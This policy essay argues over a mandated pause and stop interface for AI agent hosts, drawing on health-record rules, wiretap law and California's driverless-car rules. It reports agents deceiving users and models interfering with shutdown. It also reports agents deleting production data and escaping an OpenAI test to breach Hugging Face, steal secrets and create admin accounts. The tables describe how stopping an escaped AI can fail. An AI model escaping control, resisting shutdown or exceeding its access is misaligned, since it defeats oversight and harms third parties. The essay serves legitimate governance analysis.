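Montenegro (2026), in *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, argues that market forces will not produce one control layer for all agents. Montenegro is an analyst at Futurum, a research firm that works for many technology companies.

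Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all support the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents communicate with tools. Montenegro thinks they were able to agree on it because no platform gave up anything valuable. An agent that can reach more tools is more useful, whoever made the agent.

In this view, control over what agents may do is different because lists of approved agents, rules for their use and records of their actions tie customers to a platform. A vendor that relied on a competitor's system for these would weaken its own hold on the customer. Montenegro therefore expects the market for controls to remain divided permanently, even as the technology matures.

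As evidence, Montenegro points out that Microsoft released its specification six days after the OWASP Agent Control Standard, with different interception points and verdicts. In June 2026, major frameworks such as LangGraph and the Claude Agent SDK had no built-in support for the OWASP design. Montenegro says that adding this support within twelve months, by about mid-2027, would count against the prediction, while continued reliance on customer-maintained connectors would confirm it.

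One objection is that the OWASP design resembles the Model Context Protocol, because it defines how a host requests a decision and leaves the decision to others. Montenegro replies that a hook determines whether an action proceeds, which affects liability and who is in charge. A platform that gives up control of the hook gives up something commercially valuable.

The similarity between Codex and Claude Code weakens this reply. OpenAI adopted Anthropic's format for the hook where a check decides whether a tool call may run. That gave Anthropic no control, because the check still belongs to the customer. The reply therefore seems stronger for registries and audit records than for hook formats. Two specifications in one week are also weak evidence of permanent division, since competing designs often appear before an industry settles on one.

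Montenegro accepts that regulation could change the outcome. According to the report, SAML and OAuth, two standards for logging in and sharing access, spread everywhere because compliance rules forced companies to adopt them. This explanation is doubtful for OAuth, which also spread through consumer apps that used people's existing accounts. But the general point supports a mandate. If banking regulators required controls that worked across platforms, vendors that wanted banks as customers would have to supply them.

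Where no such rule exists, Montenegro advises companies to reduce ungoverned activity rather than aim for complete coverage, much as shops limit theft without expecting to end it. Independent companies could also combine information from several platforms. The retail group could buy such a service now, but it could send each host only the commands that the host's vendor has chosen to build.

### Electronic health records

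In 2008 only about 9% of US hospitals had even a basic electronic record system. The HITECH Act of 2009 paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified systems and use them in specified ways. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, and from 2015 Medicare reduced payments to those who didn't take part. The subsidies eventually totalled more than $35 billion. By 2015, 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system.

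The subsidies seem to have caused much of this growth. Health-policy researchers Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that qualified for them with hospitals that didn't, such as psychiatric hospitals. Between 2011 and 2015, adoption rose by about 14 percentage points a year in the eligible hospitals and about 3 in the others.

But the new systems often couldn't exchange records. In 2015 fewer than a third of hospitals could find, send and receive patients' records electronically and add outside records to their own systems. Vendors could charge for each connection to a competitor's product. Some hospitals also had little wish to share, because patients can leave more easily when their records are easy to transfer. In a survey of people who ran health-data exchanges, published in 2017, half said that vendors routinely blocked information and a quarter said that hospitals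 did. The exchanges depended on vendors and sometimes competed with them, so these answers may exaggerate the problem.

#### How eClinicalWorks passed its test

Doctors could claim the subsidies only for certified software, so vendors had a strong incentive to pass the test. Certified software had to be able to use a standard national set of drug codes. According to the US Justice Department, eClinicalWorks typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software, instead of letting the software retrieve any code from the full list. The product passed. The department also alleged that the software didn't accurately record users' actions in its audit log and didn't meet the requirements for moving data to another system.

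In May 2017 the company and three of its founders agreed to settle for about $155 million, without admitting wrongdoing. The company also had to let customers transfer their data to another vendor free of charge. Brendan Delaney, a technician who had worked on the system for New York City, had started the case under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over false claims for public money.

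If a host vendor cheated on its test in a similar way, the False Claims Act would help only if the host was paid for with public money. A mandate for agent hosts would need its own penalties, and probably protection or rewards for employees who report a false certificate.

#### From a required function to a standard interface

Congress banned "information blocking" in December 2016. The ban covers practices likely to interfere with accessing, exchanging or using electronic health information, with exceptions for purposes such as privacy and security. Vendors can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. Enforcement of these penalties began in September 2023, almost seven years after the law passed.

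US rules adopted in 2015 also required certified products to include a programming interface through which other software could request patients' data, but let each vendor choose the format. A 2020 rule replaced this functional duty with a common interface, requiring vendors to supply one standard, called FHIR, by the end of 2022. Epic, the largest vendor of hospital record systems, urged its customers to oppose the 2020 rule before it became final, arguing that it would put patients' privacy at risk.

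Exchange has improved since then. In federal surveys, the share of hospitals that at least sometimes find, send, receive and incorporate outside records rose from 46% in 2018 to 70% in 2023. Only 43% did all four routinely in 2023. The standard interface doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the rise began before the deadline and the ban on information blocking took effect during the same period.

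The change doesn't appear to have hurt the largest vendor. KLAS, a health-technology research firm, put Epic's share of US acute-care hospitals at about 31% in 2020 and 42% in 2024. Epic might have grown even faster without the rule, but the figures give little support to the fear that a common interface must make a leading vendor lose customers.

Agent hosts don't need subsidies to spread, so the later history of health records is more relevant. A vendor could supply a compulsory pause command and still charge outside monitoring companies for every use, limit how often they could call it, or give its own monitoring product faster access. Certification wouldn't reveal these practices if the laboratory tested only whether the command worked. A law could require vendors to give outside tools the same speed, data and prices as their own. It would need an exception for genuine security threats,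 and vendors would have a reason to interpret that exception broadly.

### Liability, insurance and contracts

Opponents of a mandate can argue that customers will obtain stop controls through private agreements. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, discusses companies that already ask AI vendors for contract terms resembling a kill switch, because they can't unplug a system that runs on somebody else's computers. The interview is evidence of some demand, but it doesn't include the number of such contracts or how often vendors agree, so it doesn't show that the demand is enough to make a mandate unnecessary.

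Contracts can be changed faster than a statute. The retail group could require every vendor to respond to a pause within ten seconds and pay compensation if it failed. But the twelve vendors might still each use a different command. To avoid that, the group could name one specification in all twelve contracts. If enough large customers chose the same one, vendors would have a common interface without a law. The small shop has much less influence, since it probably accepts each vendor's standard terms.

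Liability gives vendors another reason to build controls, because a company that expects to pay for damage will try to prevent it. But it can be hard to prove who caused the damage. Bhargava notes that a court may have to consider the model, the data, how a company managed the system, and how these interacted. Some US states won't accept the defence that the AI itself was to blame, so some company must answer for the harm, but this doesn't settle which one. If the payments agent on host B sends $640 instead of $64, the host's vendor may blame the model, while the model's provider blames the host. Without compatible logs, the shop may be unable to show which is right, so even a system based on liability depends partly on good records.

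The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers injury, property damage and the destruction of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A person who lost money because an agent withheld a refund would have to rely on other law.

The risk of large losses doesn't always lead firms to install good controls. Knight Capital had to bear the cost of its own trading errors, yet it had no procedure for stopping its order program. Liability may influence other firms more after a disaster, when they can see what it cost.

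Insurers could demand controls before a disaster. From about 2021, many insurers began to require companies seeking cover against cyberattacks to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to a password. Insurance can therefore spread a safety measure without a statute. But insurers generally accepted many kinds of authentication, so their requirement was closer to a duty to provide a function than to a common interface.

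Insurance for agents is at an earlier stage. AIUC, a start-up that launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents. Other insurers may avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses for January 2026 that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives the shop a reason to be careful, but it also removes an insurer that might have inspected the agent's controls.

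If large customers and insurers named the same specification, a mandate would add little for the businesses they deal with. It would matter more to small firms with no power to negotiate, and to people such as the shop's customers, who have no contract with the host's vendor and may not know which host handled their refund.

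## Who may use the interface, and what happens if it is misused

A shop's fraud team, a host's vendor and a government agency could all send the same pause command, so a law that requires the command must also specify who may send it. The risks look manageable if the organisation that deploys an agent controls the commands, but they grow quickly if outsiders can send commands to many organisations at once. A 1994 US wiretap law required an interface for outsiders, and foreign hackers later copied information connected with court-ordered requests. California has been more cautious with driverless cars. Its officials send emergency instructions to the manufacturer, which then directs the cars.

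### Four possible overseers

| Overseer | Commands it plausibly needs | What could go wrong if it had more |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for whom the agent is working | Pause or stop the user's own task, approve or refuse its actions, see its record | The user could restart work that the fraud team had paused, or read other people's messages |
| The deploying organisation | Pause, resume, block, approve and read logs for its own agents | It could interfere with work that a shared agent was doing for another company |
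| The host's or model's vendor | Pause a faulty version, block a broken function, read technical logs without customers' messages | It could stop a customer's business during a dispute over a bill, or study the customer's records |
| The state | Order an organisation to pause particular agents in an emergency, obtain logs through legal process | It could halt lawful businesses on poor evidence, or watch people without a warrant |

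The deploying organisation needs the widest powers because it connected the tools and knows which tasks it can safely interrupt, but those powers should cover only its own work. If the shop's support agent hands a refund to a payments agent on another company's host, the shop should be able to pause that refund, but not refunds the payments agent is handling for other shops. The identifier that links delegated tasks could show which tasks each organisation may interrupt.

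Vendors have a good reason to intervene when they find a fault that their customers don't know about yet. A vendor that runs the host on its own servers can already cut customers off, so a pause command would give it little new power. It would give vendors more new power over customers who run the host on their own computers.

Resuming an agent needs stricter rules than pausing one. Otherwise, an employee could restart an agent that the fraud team had just paused. The law could let any authorised overseer pause an agent within its remit, but let only that overseer, or one above it, lift the pause. Vendors' pauses would need an exception, as the following example shows.

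### When an agent should not obey at once

Suppose a hospital's agent watches laboratory results at night and pages a doctor when one is dangerous. It claims each result before acting on it, which removes the result from the nurses' list to prevent duplicate work. At 2:10 a.m. the host's vendor discovers that the current version can send files to the wrong customer, and orders every agent on that version to pause. The hospital's agent has just claimed a blood test showing enough potassium to stop the patient's heart, but hasn't yet paged anyone.

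If the host obeys at once, no doctor hears about the result and the nurses can't see it. If the host ignores the order, it may send patients' files to strangers. A better response separates the faulty function from the rest of the work:

1. At 2:10 the host blocks all file transfers and accepts no new results.
2. The agent pages the doctor about the potassium.
3. The host returns every unfinished result to the nurses' list and alerts the night manager.
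4. By 2:15 the host pauses the agent and confirms this to the vendor.

The vendor immediately gets the protection it needs. But the hospital must have written the handover plan beforehand, and the pause command must specify the faulty function, the urgency and the longest acceptable delay, because the host can't determine these from "pause" alone.

The five minutes are dangerous if an intruder has taken control of the agent. The vendor would then need to order an immediate stop, and a separate, simpler program would have to page the doctor and restore the nurses' list. A hospital without such a program shouldn't use the agent for this job, because an ordinary crash would leave the patient in the same danger.

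The hospital and the vendor may still disagree after 2:15. The hospital is responsible for the patients, so it should be able to restart the agent with file transfers blocked, and the log should record who made that decision. If only the vendor could lift the pause, it would be deciding how the hospital runs its wards without being able to see the patients.

### The wiretap law of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is a US precedent for an interface that companies must open to outsiders. Congress passed it in October 1994 because digital equipment was making telephones harder to tap. It requires telephone carriers to be able to isolate one customer's communications, along with data such as the numbers called, and deliver them to an agency that has a court order or other lawful authority.

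The Act doesn't let agencies dictate equipment design. It gives a safe harbour to carriers that follow a published industry standard. The industry finished its standard in December 1997, more than three years after the law passed. The FBI complained that the standard left out functions investigators needed, while privacy groups objected to some that it included, such as reporting a mobile phone's location.

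In 1999, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, added six of the functions that the FBI wanted. A federal appeals court threw out four of them the next year, partly because the FCC hadn't properly explained how it had weighed cost and privacy. The FCC restored them in 2002. Settling what the interface had to do therefore took more than seven years from the law's passage, even though the law left the design to industry.

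Carriers and the government also argued about money. Congress authorised $500 million to adapt equipment installed by the start of 1995, and expected carriers to pay for adapting most later equipment. But carriers had bought a great deal of equipment after that date and before any standard existed. Industry estimates of the total cost were well above $500 million. A mandate for agent hosts could avoid this dispute by covering only versions that vendors release after the regulator has published the specification and its tests.

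CALEA also guards against misuse. A carrier may activate a wiretap on its premises only with lawful authority and through the deliberate action of one of its own employees, so an agency with a court order still has to ask the carrier to activate it.

#### What officials confirmed about Salt Typhoon

In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to China had reached systems that US carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. Security researchers call the group Salt Typhoon. On 13 November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in a joint statement that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. According to the agencies, the hackers:

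- stole customers' call records
- compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics
- copied some information that was subject to US law-enforcement requests under court orders

The statement didn't identify the systems that held the copied information. In December, NBC News reported that, according to an FBI official, the hackers had accessed the systems carriers use to comply with CALEA, among others. Neither account establishes that the hackers first got in through those systems or used them to start their own wiretaps. The intrusions show that compulsory surveillance systems are a valuable target for someone already inside a network, but not that the carriers would have been safe without those systems.

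The intrusions also exposed a disagreement about what CALEA requires. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the Act obliges carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. In November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC withdrew the ruling. A law for agent hosts would need to spell out their duty to secure the interface.

In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated the interception software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had supplied the software with them, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing lawful wiretaps. That program would have kept its own record of lawful wiretaps, and without it Vodafone had no list to check against the wiretaps running on the exchanges.

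The shop would soon notice an unauthorized pause, because its agent would stop answering emails. Of the three functions in the proposal for hosts, logging is the most like a wiretap, because a thief who could request the logs might read customers' messages for months while the agent ran normally. Permission to read logs should therefore be separate from permission to pause.

### California's instructions to driverless cars

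Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send the manufacturer of a driverless fleet an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area that the cars must leave or avoid. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. The cars may take longer to get out, because the limit covers only issuing the direction. A violation can lead to the restriction or suspension of the manufacturer's permit, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

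The statute limits the power to emergencies, meaning sudden events that demand immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Each message must include a duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, although the official can extend it. When an official first asks to use the system, the manufacturer has 30 business days to supply the information both sides need.

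The California DMV originally proposed a broader power. Its *Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2025) required cars to stay out until the agency that sent the message let them return. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records the change to a stated duration. An official's order to pause an agent should also expire, so that a forgotten order doesn't keep a business closed. But the agent shouldn't restart by itself when the order expires, because the deploying organisation should first decide whether it is safe to resume.

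The statute is weaker on checking who sent a message. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can all send one by any commonly available means of communication, and there is no explicit rule for confirming the sender's identity. The set-up period lets both sides agree on a method. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands", but this is a general duty to resist cyberattacks.

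For a single car, officials can also reach a human operator within 30 seconds, by telephone or through a device in the car. The operator can immobilise the car or move it as the officials direct. If the car has a manual override, police and firefighters at the scene must be able to use it, and the manufacturer must train them.

The rules also treat a stopped car as a possible hazard. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to report details of test cars that get stuck in a traffic lane. The details include whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks, and whether several of the manufacturer's cars stopped close together at the same time.

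California's system relies on a manufacturer that monitors its cars constantly and can turn a general instruction into a safe route for each one. Agents rarely have a single company that can do the equivalent. The shop knows what its agent is doing but can't afford staff who answer within 30 seconds all night. The host's vendor may have such staff, but it doesn't know which of its customers' tasks are safe to interrupt. An emergency order for agents would probably have to go to both the shop and the vendor.

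### A shared target for attackers

With a common interface, attackers would have only one design to study, and finding a weakness in it could let them stop many agents. An intruder could do harm just by stopping them. If the retail group's support agents were paused during a holiday sale, customers would go elsewhere, and if an agent at the hospital were paused, a patient could die.

The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes a similar argument against the federal shutdown bill. It describes a mandatory kill switch as a vulnerability built in on purpose and compares it with the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. The piece acknowledges that a kill switch puts availability at risk, rather than secrecy as the chip did.

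The comparison also misdescribes the chip's flaw. The flaw that the researcher Matt Blaze published in 1994 let users encrypt their messages while defeating the government's access. It didn't let outsiders read those messages, although the piece claims that it let unauthorised people exploit the government's access. Model providers can also already take their models offline, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026, so the bill would largely require a power they already have.

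The security objection is stronger against a mandate for hosts, because the mandate would add remote commands to some products that don't have them now. But part of the danger comes from central control rather than the common format. If the retail group wrote twelve connectors so that one program could stop all its agents, an attacker who took over that program could also stop them all.

A common format also adds the risk that many hosts will share the same flaw. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that exposed data on hundreds of thousands of websites. Products that followed the same encryption standard but used different code were unaffected. Host vendors could limit the damage from such a bug by writing their own implementations of the interface, but a mistake in the specification would still affect all of them.

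Designers have several ways to make misuse harder:

| Safeguard | How it might work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The host accepts only commands signed with a key that the deploying organisation has registered | A stolen key works until somebody cancels it |
| Local-only commands | The host accepts the most powerful commands only from the organisation's own network or at the machine itself | An outside monitoring company can't use them |
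| Two-person rule | A second person must confirm a command that affects more than, say, ten agents | Confirmation takes time, especially at night |
| Limited scope | A key can pause refund agents for one hour, but can't read logs, approve payments or reach other agents | Staff have more keys to manage and may have the wrong one in an emergency |
| Logged use | The host records each command where the sender can't alter the record, and alerts the deploying organisation | The alert comes after the misuse has begun |

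Limiting a key's scope matters most when the key can approve actions. A thief with a stolen pause key could disrupt the shop, but a thief with a key that returns "allow" could let through a large refund that the fraud check had held for approval.

The safeguards must also allow a quick response. One employee should be able to pause one agent immediately, because a mistaken pause would do little harm and a delay might do more. A command to stop every agent in the group could wait a minute for a second person to approve it. California's manual override is a working example of a local command, and CALEA's employee rule resembles a two-person rule. But CALEA's rule covers only activating a wiretap, so it couldn't protect information that carriers already held.

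With these safeguards, premise 5 is plausible for commands that the deploying organisation controls, because the organisation already has authority over its agents and suffers directly if it stops them by mistake. The premise is much less plausible for a standing key that lets an outsider reach agents in many organisations, since a single theft or error could affect all of them.

### The dispute over state orders

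In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who may use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 raised all three questions.

The Commerce Department acted through a letter to one company, Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

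Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the factual dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, claimed that a way around Fable's safeguards could help someone operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which also appeared in other public models. It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export".

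No court settled these questions. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June (HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026)). CEPA, a think tank, criticises the lack of warning or a transition period and argues that the order hurt people who used the models to defend against cyberattacks. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that every model has vulnerabilities, so a government that can shut one down whenever somebody reports a flaw could do so at almost any time.

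Some critics of the order accept that the state needs such a power. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and define a process for using it. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government uses blunt tools because there is no trusted process and there are no proportionate remedies.

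#### Matching the order to the incident

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) and their colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, from the chips to the network. Each level has an "intervention owner" with the technical ability to act, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. They advise officials to keep their response proportionate by working out, before they issue an order, where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to verify the result.

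Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, arrange the options for stopping an escaped system from the most precise to the bluntest:

| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that no human knows about |
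| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Several private network operators | One missed connection keeps it online |
| Cut off the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the computers running |

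Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly today. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

The table has no separate step for the host, though Feldgoise and colleagues mention blocking a harness as one response to a criminal misusing a commercial model. Pausing an agent at its host would usually be less disruptive than shutting down the model. If the retail group's refund agents began paying strangers, the narrowest effective step would be to ask the group to pause them. Ordering the model's provider to shut it down would also stop the hospital's agent if it used the same model. A pause command would not work on an agent that has escaped its host, so officials would need broader measures.

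#### Acting before a court has ruled

Under the House of Representatives bill, a shutdown order would take effect before any judge had reviewed it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security didn't answer the company's request for reconsideration within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court. The bill doesn't expressly prevent that court from suspending the order, but the system would stay off until it did.

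A mistaken order can do most of its damage before a judge sees the case, though supporters can reasonably answer that a hearing would come too late if an agent were attacking a power company. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer not to sue. Under the bill, only the company that receives the order has a right to appeal. A hospital that lost its agent would get a notice, if practicable, but no right to appeal.

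Under US wiretap law, investigators may begin some emergency wiretaps without a court order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours and stop if the judge refuses. A similar rule would let officials halt a dangerous agent at once. Officials would then have to bring the case to court, rather than leaving that to the company.

#### Objections to orders and objections to the interface

Critics of state orders may not object to a common interface. The June order worked without one because the government only had to send a letter to a company that controlled its own models. A legislature could also require every host to accept a pause command without giving any official a key. CyberScoop's warning that foreign governments will avoid American agents with a remote kill switch applies much less if the customer holds the only key. But the risk of a stolen key or a shared flaw would remain even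 if the state had no role.

The two issues are still connected, because a common command would make state orders easier to carry out. Orders could become narrower, since officials could have twelve identified agents paused and leave the model running for everyone else. Orders could also become more frequent. Officials may hesitate to withdraw a model worldwide, but pausing the agents of a few unpopular companies would attract less attention.

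Governments also tend to find new uses for an interface once it exists. CALEA originally covered telephone carriers, and in 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and many internet calling services. A law for agent hosts could guard against this by allowing only the deploying organisation to issue keys and requiring officials to send their orders to that organisation. A regulator couldn't then give itself a key by changing a rule, although a later legislature could amend the law.

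## Agents that a host requirement would not reach

A legal duty on agent hosts would cover companies that run agents on commercial hosts, but not criminals who build their own hosts. Judging by incident records, accidents seem to account for much of the harm agents have done so far. A host interface could prevent some of these accidents, mainly by blocking dangerous actions, since pausing an agent often comes too late. Whether premise 6 holds therefore depends on which harms lawmakers most want to prevent.

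### Accidents and attacks in the incident records

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) covers 199 agent incidents that became public between January 2025 and October 2026. In 72 of them, an agent did harm outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common harm was lost data. Incidents without an attacker grew from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while attacks grew from 50 to 59.

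These figures probably overstate the share of accidents, because Wang and colleagues left out incidents in which an agent's owner was malicious. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows a more even split. Among generative AI agents that took the harmful action themselves, it lists 44 attacks that did real harm and 34 failures without an attacker.

Neither dataset shows how often agents fail. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on what people choose to disclose, and that reports seldom mention controls that worked. Public reports also omit useful evidence such as an agent's reasoning and browser history, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. Both datasets sort incidents mainly by cause and setting, not by who controlled the host, so the number of accidents on commercial hosts is uncertain. General statistics on AI incidents are even less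 useful here because deepfakes dominate them. TechRound reports this pattern in one database's 346 cases for 2025.

### Fast and irreversible actions

Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about kill switches and rollbacks are strongest for fast, irreversible actions. They add that oversight is even harder when several agents interact, and that close supervision is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

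Supporters of a mandate can reply that its main target is ordinary accidents on commercial hosts, where many dangerous actions are easy to name in advance. For example, Claude Code once deleted DataTalks.Club's production systems with a command designed for deleting infrastructure. A rule could have held that command for approval, while pausing the agent a few seconds later might have saved nothing.

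Tests by Wang and colleagues partly support this reply. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline and ran five current models on them. The models caused no harm when a user had to confirm their actions. But the user was simulated and approved only what the task called for, so the tests didn't cover tired staff who approve everything.

Other accidents are harder to foresee. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database. In a reconstruction of the incident, an agent fixes a bug and then runs the project's tests, which erase the live records because the tests and the website share a database. Current models erased the records in about half of the runs. Running tests is routine, so a check of the command alone would probably allow it. Wang and colleagues advise keeping production credentials out of the agent's reach, which would prevent the deletion even if nobody had foreseen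 the command.

The reply also assumes that the agent isn't trying to avoid its overseer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and 25 of those involved both overreach and deception. In some experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a stop control needs to run where the agent can't change it.

### Five cases

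| Agent | Would the interface exist? | Who would use it? | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's agent on a commercial host | Yes | The company's staff or monitoring software | Usually, if the company has connected it and acts in time |
| A hobbyist's agent on a modified open-source host | Only if the hobbyist keeps it | The hobbyist | For the hobbyist's own mistakes |
| An agent that starts sub-agents on another firm's host | On both hosts, if the law covers both | The company that began the task | Only if the pause follows the task to the second host |
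| A criminal's agent on a private host with an open-weight model | No | Nobody | No |
| An agent that has left its assigned environment | On the original host, if the law covers it | The organisation that runs that host | Partly, while that host still runs the agent |

#### A company's agent on a commercial host

The shop's support agent is the easiest case. The vendor is a known company that regulators can test and fine, and the fraud team has the authority and a reason to stop the agent. The main weakness is that the shop may never connect the interface or may have nobody watching at night. A rule that automatically blocks large refunds would still work then, but a person or a monitoring program would have to send a pause command.

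#### A modified open-source host

Lawmakers could require an open-source project to include the interface, but anyone who downloads the host can delete that part of the code. Regulators would rarely find out, because nobody inspects the programs on a home computer the way California can check a car for modified software when it comes in for inspection.

Many hobbyists would have good reason to keep the interface. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant on the open-source host OpenClaw that lost its user's instruction to suggest deletions without carrying them out, and then deleted more than 200 emails. If the user had noticed after 50, a working pause would have saved most of the rest. The interface would do much less for other people affected by an agent. If a hobbyist's agent began sending abusive messages, the recipients would have no authority to pause it and would have to ask the email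 provider to block the account.

#### Sub-agents on another firm's host

Suppose the shop pauses its support agent just after the agent has passed a refund to the payments agent on host B. To stop the refund, the pause command must also reach host B. If host B's vendor is in a country that doesn't require an interruption interface, the vendor may not have built a way to receive the command.

A law could deal with part of the problem by forbidding covered hosts to delegate payments, deletions and similar actions to a host that can't accept a pause. The shop would then have fewer payment services to choose from.

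The shop may also not know that a second agent exists, because a tool that looks like a simple refund service might run an agent of its own. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty a "many-hands problem", in which several companies each have part of the control and information. The companies that make agents' tools often fall outside the EU AI Act's main categories. A host requirement would have the same gap unless it also covered tools that contain agents.

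#### A criminal's own host

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A criminal who combined one with a home-made host would have no reason to include a pause command, and no vendor or model provider could cut the agent off. This gap may grow, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon match the hacking abilities of the models in the July incident.

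Some attackers use commercial hosts instead. AI Incident Database's *Agentic AI system* lists a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group linked to the Chinese state reportedly used Claude Code. An interface that gives control to the deploying organisation would not help here, because the attackers are the deploying organisation. The vendor or the model's provider would have to suspend the attackers' accounts, which doesn't require a common interface.

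### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, and the test environment had no direct internet access. Agents escaped anyway and searched for the answers to the test. They compromised, without human direction, parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

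In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, that took part in an unauthorised network. Wang and colleagues report that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to unexpected activity by the agents, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
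| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI investigates again and takes the affected service offline |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 (UTC), and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
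| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the research model's family and locked the weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity |

Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI connected it with the test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff closed the paths the agents had used to enter, revoked stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They did this without knowing which model the agents used or who was running them.

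#### Whether a host interface would have mattered

A standard pause command would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents itself and could have stopped the test on 27 June, but its staff didn't recognise how serious the activity was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. It also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

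A quick way to pause many agents could have helped more on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of machines inside OpenAI. Staff needed some of that time to work out what the alert meant. But OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by type of agent, workload or task, which suggests its earlier controls were too slow or imprecise. The attack on Hugging Face had already ended, so a faster pause would have protected only OpenAI and any later targets.

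OpenAI could shut the agents down because the models still ran on its computers, but stopping them was only part of the work. Staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. The agents had also used accounts on four outside services, one as a relay and another for storage, according to OpenAI (2026). A pause doesn't cancel a stolen password or end a program that an agent has started on somebody else's server. If an agent copied its model to a computer outside OpenAI's control, a pause at the original host would not affect the copy.

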